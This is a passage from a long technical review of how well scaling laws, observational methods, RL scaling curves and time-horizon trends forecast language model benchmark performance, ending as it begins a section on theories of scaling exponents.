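The ten-step task suggests a possible reason why such a formula would fit. The logarithm of the whole-task score is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step. If −log of the accuracy per step falls as a power law, −log of the score does too, with the same exponent and ten times the coefficient. Krajewski and colleagues do not explain why their formula works, and they list this as a limitation.

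They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. Some tests were much easier to predict than others:

| Test | What it covers | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 |
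| ARC Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 5.6 |

In a separate comparison on the same models, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to compounding, in which a mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the second step. On the steep part of an S-shaped curve, a small mistake in the loss becomes a large one in the score.

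Their result depends on several choices that made prediction easier. They left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test. The models in the main fits all had 20 training tokens per parameter and used the same training method. When they trained a second series on general web text alone, scores on eight tests still followed the formula, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance, so a curve fitted to one mixture of text can't be used to forecast the scores of a model trained on another. The extrapolation also covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, less than a factor of ten.

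### Predicting one test from others

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models to fit a curve, but they can test released models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and nearly 80% came from just one, which was roughly an overall average. Within a family, these combinations rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how much capability they gained from the same compute.

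They then used the three numbers to predict performance on harder tasks, including four that Wei's group had called emergent. They fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of weaker models, and the scores of stronger models fell close to those curves. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, the weaker models had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and for two kinds of arithmetic they had used at most a quarter of that. With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps were steep but continuous rises, and the researchers could often predict where a rise would happen from models that were barely better than chance.

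They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, which is unusual in this field. The curves still predicted performance well, even though the largest of these models, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, was trained with about 450 times the compute cut-off for their main fits. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, from models that scored more than ten points lower.

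The method makes its predictions from the new model's own scores on standard tests, so someone has to train the model first. It shows that a model's performance on hard tasks is usually in line with its performance on easier ones, which is useful to a company choosing between finished models. To forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, one would first have to predict its standard scores from compute, and any error in that step would carry over into the forecast.

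Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, extended the idea by predicting the missing scores in a table of 72 models and 29 tasks, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. While compiling the table, they found that published scores for the same model on the same test often differed, typically by up to 10 points, because the prompt wording, model version or number of questions varied. These discrepancies limit every forecast that relies on published scores. An error of 2 points is meaningful only if the new model and the old ones are tested with the same procedure.

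### Tasks that follow no simple curve

Most of the successful forecasts covered well-known tests, which researchers tend to choose because they give clear results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a wider range of 46 tasks, taken from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. It checked whether the score on each task was close to a straight-line function of the loss, after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this test. On each of the others, scores either got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

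That figure makes tasks look a little less predictable than they are, because a steep S-shaped rise fails the test even though Ruan and colleagues predicted several. It also comes from one set of models, and the same task can behave differently in another. Of ten tasks that Lourie and colleagues compared across two studies, three showed a different pattern in each. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss.

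A more flexible method can do better on irregular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, published in January 2026, replaces the formula with a small neural network that learns how scores tend to develop from the results of many open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen. The method needs a record of the model's scores so far, and it can only learn patterns that have already occurred in other models. Still, the result gives some support to forecasting without an explanation, because nobody had to know why scores improve steadily on some tasks and get worse on others.

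### When two identical runs disagree

Researchers usually fit curves to one training run at each scale, which hides another source of error. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds normally end with nearly the same loss, but their scores on a particular task may be very different.

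Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with hundreds of random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

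The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the answers instead of counting exact matches, so harsh scoring didn't cause the split. This is the strongest evidence that a changed form of emergence survived the 2023 critique. Individual runs divide sharply into those that learn the skill and those that don't, but the probability that a run learns it can change smoothly with scale.

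To test this on language models without hundreds of full training runs, they took two existing models, randomly scrambled their final layers, and retrained them on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text came from MMLU, some copies of the smaller model scored almost nothing and others scored 25% or more, while all copies of the larger model scored around 25% or better. But guessing would also score 25%, and the low-scoring copies had mostly failed to learn the required answer format, so the split is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

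*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a follow-up that used ordinary pre-training, compares ten seeds of each of five models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It finds that some abilities appear abruptly and at unpredictable points in training. They appear when a model learns which earlier words the task requires it to use. No comparable experiment exists for the largest models, because nobody trains one ten times to see how much the results vary.

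A developer planning one large training run needs to predict both the probability that the run will learn a skill and its likely score if it does. A single curve of average scores doesn't provide either. Suppose that at some scale 30% of runs learn a skill and score 90% on a test of it, while the rest score 5%. The average is about 31%, a score that no run would get.

### Equal loss and different text

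Before converting loss into scores, it helps to know whether two models with the same loss can do the same things. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the right answers to questions from tests such as MMLU and ARC. The two losses followed a curve of the form

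L(task) = K × (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(task)

where the two E's are floors, and K and κ are fitted constants.

They then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in or the optimizer's settings made little or no difference, and even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved the curve only slightly.

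This is encouraging for a developer who keeps the same text and scales up. But the result is about loss on the right answers, which a model can lower without scoring any better. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the right answers followed the curve well. The formula also leaves out loss on the wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues found so important.

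By 2026 some researchers were treating the finding as a working rule. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues write that loss fully captures capability as long as the training data stay the same, so they compare designs by loss alone. They checked this on a few tasks that give a signal in very small models, such as the easier ARC questions, and found that two designs with equal loss got similar accuracy. Comparing loss alone seems reasonable for choosing between designs. It doesn't predict the score at a lower loss than any model has reached, and they say that such scores are often impossible to predict in advance.

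Lower loss does not always mean better performance on tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models that had identical pre-training loss but differed substantially on tasks, and cases in machine translation where the translations got worse while the loss kept falling. It recommends tracking a separate measure for each task instead, and tests this by predicting final accuracy from checkpoints that had used about one eighteenth of the compute.

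When the training text changes, the choice of text for measuring loss can decide which model looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue, the two groups of models had the same scores at a given loss when loss was measured on C4. When the same models' loss was measured on a collection of computer code, those trained on C4 seemed far better for their loss, though no model's score had changed. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with loss measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better with loss measured on code. Most developers change the training data for their next run, so they can't assume that the old conversion from loss to scores still applies.

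### Averages and single tasks

Averaging over many tasks removes some of this noise. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI compared forecasts of average scores with forecasts of individual task scores, using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the difficult tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. His predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by an average of 18 points. That was still better than chance, but an error that large could be the difference between a model that is useless for a job and one that is fairly good at it.

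The size of the improvement shows that the errors were partly shared. If the forecasts for BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks were each off by about 18 points and the errors were independent, the forecast of the average should be off by only about 4 points, because averaging shrinks independent errors by the square root of the number of tasks. But when a model is better or worse than its compute suggests, the forecasts for many tasks are off in the same direction, and averaging over more tasks doesn't cancel those errors. Such errors were likely because Owen's models came from several developers with different data and methods.

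Gadre's group had also found that the average over 46 tasks followed a clearer trend than the individual tasks did. Lourie, Hu and Cho found only 18 of those same tasks to be predictable. Both findings can be right, because a decline on one task and a sudden improvement on another can offset each other in an average.

A newer approach forecasts the best score developers can expect to reach, rather than the typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of finished models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

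They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The limits held up well on four of the six tests, where between about 96% and 100% of the newer models fell below a line meant to have 98% below it. In mathematics, the limit kept rising over time at the same compute. Models fresh from pre-training scored well below the limit in mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro, so a mathematics score depends heavily on later training, which the compute figure leaves out.

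The stability is weaker evidence about scale, because Zhang and colleagues restricted this check to amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. It shows that the relation lasted for some months, but not that it extends to larger models. A flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for their S-shaped curve.

### Which scores a forecaster can trust

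The safest task forecast for a model with ten times the compute is its average score over many tests on which smaller models already score well above chance. Krajewski's and Owen's results suggest an error of a few percentage points if the developer keeps the training text and method fixed, and perhaps twice that or more if the models come from different developers. Forecasts this accurate are enough to reject the claim that the curves can predict only loss. But an average doesn't show which particular abilities will improve, and that is the more serious part of the objection.

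A single test can be nearly as predictable if it meets some further conditions. It needs enough questions to show small improvements, and the scores used in the fit should all come from the same testing procedure. For code and tasks with many steps, the forecaster should extrapolate the logarithm of the success rate. For multiple-choice questions, the forecaster needs to know how the loss is changing on the wrong answers as well as the right ones. If the results of repeated small runs fall into two groups, the forecast should be a probability.

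Forecasting is hardest for tasks on which every existing model scores zero, and these are often the tasks for which people most want a forecast. The best option is to look for progress that the score doesn't show, by marking each step separately or by measuring the probability that models give to the right answer. If that probability has been rising with scale, forecasters can extend the trend. If it hasn't moved, they can't use any of these methods to predict whether the ability will appear with one more tenfold increase in scale or only after five.

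## What happens to the forecasts when training methods change

Most accurate forecasts so far came from people who kept the training method fixed while they increased the scale. Since late 2024, the leading AI companies have been changing the method. They still pretrain models on text, but much of the recent improvement has come from a second stage of training and from letting the finished model work longer on each question. A forecast made in 2024 from a pretraining curve alone could not have included the gains from either change.

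### Two routes that the pretraining formula leaves out

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result. It writes several attempts, perhaps 16, and the program marks them. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

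The other route is to use more compute when the model answers, which researchers call inference compute. The model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Each token takes compute to generate, so thirty times as much reasoning takes at least thirty times as much compute for every question.

The Chinchilla formula, L(N,D), predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so it has no term for longer reasoning or reinforcement learning (RL). It gives the same loss whether the model reasons for ten tokens or ten thousand. RL changes the values of the parameters but not their number, and the model learns from its own attempts instead of from new text. Because RL rewards right answers rather than good predictions of text, the loss on ordinary text could stay the same or even get worse while the model gets much better at mathematics.

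### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

RL might still have a scaling law of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). They trained models on mathematics problems, kept 1,000 problems aside, and after every 100 training steps measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at those problems that were right. They fitted this curve:

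R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL alone, with the pretrained model and the set of problems fixed. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

For their best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a run has made 1% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore bring nearly half of the total gain or almost none, depending on where the run starts. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the reducible loss.

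The main test was a run on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, and continued the run to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same stretch predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74.

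The S-curve did well, though the comparison slightly overstates how well. The search for its ceiling covered only values between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. The forecast also covered only a doubling of compute, about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that led early on had lower ceilings. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A developer can use the curves to choose between recipes after a fairly short trial of each, but can't apply one recipe's constants to another.

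The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. To forecast the next generation, a developer would therefore need to know how the ceiling, A, changes with pretraining, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) began to study this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using small models that solve puzzles by giving a sequence of moves. At every model size, models with more pretraining performed better after training on worked solutions, the stage just before RL. But the largest pretraining budget was about one nine-thousandth of Gopher's, so the result is evidence of the effect's direction but only weak evidence of its size at the frontier.

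### Two curves that fit equally well

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Meta has reported gains of that kind for its Muse Spark model. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, and on average each curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

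The runs then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, so the S-curve predicted it better and the straight line increasingly overshot. The first 200 steps gave a forecaster almost no way to choose between the two curves, and adding some coding problems to the training was enough to change which one was right.

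Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a simplified theory in which a model picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes rewarded strategies more likely. In this theory, each curve is an approximation that is accurate over a limited range. That explains why both fit so well, but it also means forecasters can't use the theory to determine which curve will hold further out. They would need a stronger kind of explanation to predict where a curve stops holding.

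Their forecasts were also better for mathematics than for coding or planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to problems like the ones in training. This matters because, after identical training in mathematics, the performance of two models from different families moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Even within a task, RL often raised the share of problems a model solved on its first try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries, because the model settled on fewer approaches to each problem.

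*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated much further, up to 100 times the compute, though with small game-playing agents instead of language models. An agent's average game score is hard to extrapolate because it rises in uneven jumps that don't match what the agent has learned. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore compared agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. The best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points for each tenfold increase in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual chess scale, a 241-point advantage means winning about 80% of the time.

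This regularity is in a relative rating, so a forecaster would know how often the bigger agent should beat the smaller one, but not whether the bigger one will finish the level. In one of the games, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues link this to a known fault of RL, in which learning one skill delays the learning of others. They argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment.

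### Training more or reasoning longer

If RL training and longer reasoning both raise scores, it matters which contributes more, because a developer pays for training once but for reasoning with every answer. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared them using charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

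Scores rise 30 points with each tenfold increase in the compute used for reasoning (inference) and about 16 points with each tenfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). At the lower rate, going from 20% to 80% takes nearly four tenfold increases. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, concludes that 10,000 times the RL compute improves scores roughly as much as 100 times the inference compute. The chart for o3 fits this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold.

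Developers accepted this poor rate because RL started out as a tiny part of the cost. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, then ten times as much RL multiplies the total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r):

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total after ten times the RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| Equal | 5.5 times |
| 10 times | 9.2 times |

xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought its rivals were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap factor of ten. He also estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take a million times the RL compute. That figure is shakier, because it multiplies one rough conversion (from pretraining to inference) by another (from inference to RL).

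In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning but says the data are limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. The slope can also change as training methods improve. In Khatri and colleagues' own comparison, their recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one, and Epoch AI expects that companies have made similar progress since o3. Reasoning has also become cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and another needed about 5 million that December. Even with a higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third.

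Epoch AI's objections weaken the figure of 10,000 but don't affect the table. However steep the slope is, a developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining can't scale RL up tenfold for a few per cent more money. A forecaster in 2025 who extended the recent gains from RL to 2027 was therefore extrapolating from a period when scaling RL was unusually cheap, and could not have learned this from the scores alone.

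### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on more pretraining. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a Substack essay, tests whether the model fell short of the scaling trend. It estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, and the essay assumes that Meta's methods hardly improved over that time. The essay then predicts the scores of a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores matched the predictions or slightly exceeded them.

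The check is rough because it applies one company's curve to another company's model and takes its figure for GPT-4's compute (about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations) from unofficial reports. It gives no sign of a break in the pretraining trend, but users were still disappointed with GPT-4.5. The launch presentation showed GPT-4.5 doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much, and six weeks later OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

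GPT-5 followed in August and was better at many useful tasks, including coding. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely used less compute in its final training run. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. The new reasoning methods made the later stages far more productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the older methods.

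A forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. This doesn't refute the pretraining law, because GPT-5 may well be the worse model at predicting text, as the law implies, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how well either model does. The ranking would have failed because it assumed that a model with lower loss is more useful, which had seemed dependable while every company handled the later stages of training in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated limits on benchmark scores from pretraining compute alone, also cite studies in which models with similar pretraining compute performed very differently after later training.

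Even "training compute" has become harder to define. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model used to write training data for it. Two people could reasonably plot the same model at very different points on the compute axis.

Epoch AI saw the drop in compute as temporary. It expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs once the company had learned to scale the later stages of training, and to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5.

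### Trends over time

Forecasters can also leave compute out and plot results against the date. Such a trend can continue through a change of method because it includes the results of whatever developers try next. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take, though for some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. It has each AI system attempt every task six times, then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually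 spends much less time on them itself.

METR found in a 2025 paper that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. The latest model in that paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and had a horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in February 2026. At one doubling every 207 days, its horizon should have been about 3.2 hours (2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2). METR measured about 12 hours, after correcting a mistake that had led it to report 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

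According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR warned in its 2025 paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, with time horizons doubling every three to five months, but it had data on only six models.

| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to 2025) | 3.2 hours |
| 5 months (slow end of the 2024 range) | 4.8 hours |
| 3 months (fast end of the 2024 range) | 14 hours |
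| Measured | About 12 hours |

The forecast from six recent points was better than the one from six years of data. Short windows often pick up noise, so this isn't a general argument for them. A forecaster in February 2025 needed some reason to think that the recent points belonged to a new trend. The arrival of reasoning models five months earlier was such a reason, but using it required a judgement about causes that wasn't part of METR's plot of horizons against dates.

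By January 2026, METR had enough models to measure the faster trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but METR had also changed the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. With the old set, the doubling time was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Over a year, a doubling time of 109 days multiplies the horizon by 10 and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17, so the choice of tasks alone changes a one-year forecast by a factor of 1.7.

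The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set of tasks.

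METR fits an exponential rather than an S-curve because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The same problem applies to RL. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but there may still be a ceiling, and we can't yet tell from the plot where it would be.

### Readings from late 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling roughly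 every 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. GPT-6 Astra came out 210 days after Claude Opus 4.6. Over that period, 12 hours grows to about 45 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, and to 24 hours if it doubles every 207 days. The LessWrong post predicted that progress would slow down in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute. That may still happen, but these numbers show little sign of it.

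There is more evidence of a limit on the kinds of work the trend covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes tasks in the update that require judgement. AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as it could for most of METR's original tasks.

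In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites internal OpenAI figures on real research work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may hand over harder work as the systems improve. But the figures cover real work, which is what most people want to forecast, and they suggest that people should not treat METR's trend as a trend in all work.

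The growth also depends heavily on written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do when they must answer without writing out their reasoning first. On 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the lengths of the two horizons aren't comparable, but the gap in growth rates is still large. This fits another essay by Ord, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, in which Ord found that longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on the three benchmarks examined.

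### A break in a broader index

METR's trend covers one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to be broader and combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that harder tests can replace old ones when models reach full marks.

The trend in this index also has a break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending the earlier rate from April 2024 would have predicted a gain of about 13 points by the end of 2025, roughly half the actual gain of about 25.

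Reasoning models may not fully explain the break, because they arrived in September 2024, five months after it. The estimated date of the break may be off by a few months, or some of the speed-up may have had another cause. The index records only how good the best model was at each date, so it can't be used to tell which.

There may since have been another break in the trend. In November 2026 METR reported on how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. The evidence includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the company redacted parts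 of the report. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

These breaks expose the main weakness of forecasting from dates. Researchers can't vary the date in an experiment, as they can a model's compute. A trend over time combines the effects of spending, chips, training methods and what developers choose to work on, so extending it assumes that all of these will keep changing as they have been. A forecaster therefore can't use the trend to predict what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending. The trend may also shift because developers respond to it, as people respond to policies in the Lucas critique. For instance, developers may train their models on the kinds of task that it measures.

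### One model with two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how efficiently a system works out what to do in unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model the current state of the test, returns the model's moves, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike. The foundation got the higher score using a provider adapter, which Live Science describes as closed to rival developers.

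The parameters, training text and training compute were the same in both tests, so no function of those three could have predicted both results. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter may be closer to what OpenAI's customers can get from this one. But someone who plotted an older model's score with the standard harness and GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter would see a jump that included 37 points from software outside the model.

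A milder case of this occurred when METR changed its testing software for Time Horizon 1.1. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found that o3's drop was statistically significant. A forecast of a task score can therefore be checked only if it specifies the harness, how much reasoning the model may do, and the model's training compute.

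## What current theories of scaling explain and predict

Several groups have proposed theories of why scaling works and what sets the exponent. One theory predicted the exponents on two small datasets without adjusting any constant to fit the learning curves, which extrapolation cannot do. But it has been tested only far below the scale of frontier models, and under the main competing theory, details of the data hardly affect the exponent.

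### The dimension of the data

A photograph with a million pixels is a list of at least a million numbers, but almost every such list looks like static. Photographs of faces differ in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The number of independent ways a set of data can vary is its intrinsic dimension, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that d sets the exponent for model size.

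The argument is geometrical. Suppose a network with N parameters divides the space of possible data into about N regions and fits a straight-line approximation within each. In two dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes four times as many of them, so the width shrinks as 1/N^(1/2). In d dimensions it shrinks as 1/N^(1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the width:

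reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

If d is 4, a tenfold increase in parameters removes 90% of the reducible loss. If d is 12, it removes 54%, and if d is 40, it removes 21%.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this with random "teacher" networks, which they could adjust to change d. They trained other networks to imitate the teachers, measured d and the exponent independently, and found that they matched the formula. They also tested the theory on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

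*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) summarises later work by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that shows when the argument applies. If data are plentiful and the model is too small for them, the exponent depends on the data. If the model keeps growing on a fixed dataset, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the data, because random variation averages out.

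For text, d is hard to find. It can be calculated from a measured exponent, but then the formula no longer predicts the exponent, and the result depends heavily on the fit. An exponent of 0.35 implies about 11 dimensions, while an exponent of 0.07, which an earlier study got by leaving out the floor, implies about 57. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also point out that a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth space for a network to divide up. A defender could answer that the smooth space is in the network's representations of the text, but then someone has to train a network before measuring d, which makes the theory less useful for forecasting.

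### Many small jumps that add up to a curve

Another explanation starts from skills instead of geometry. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used pieces first.

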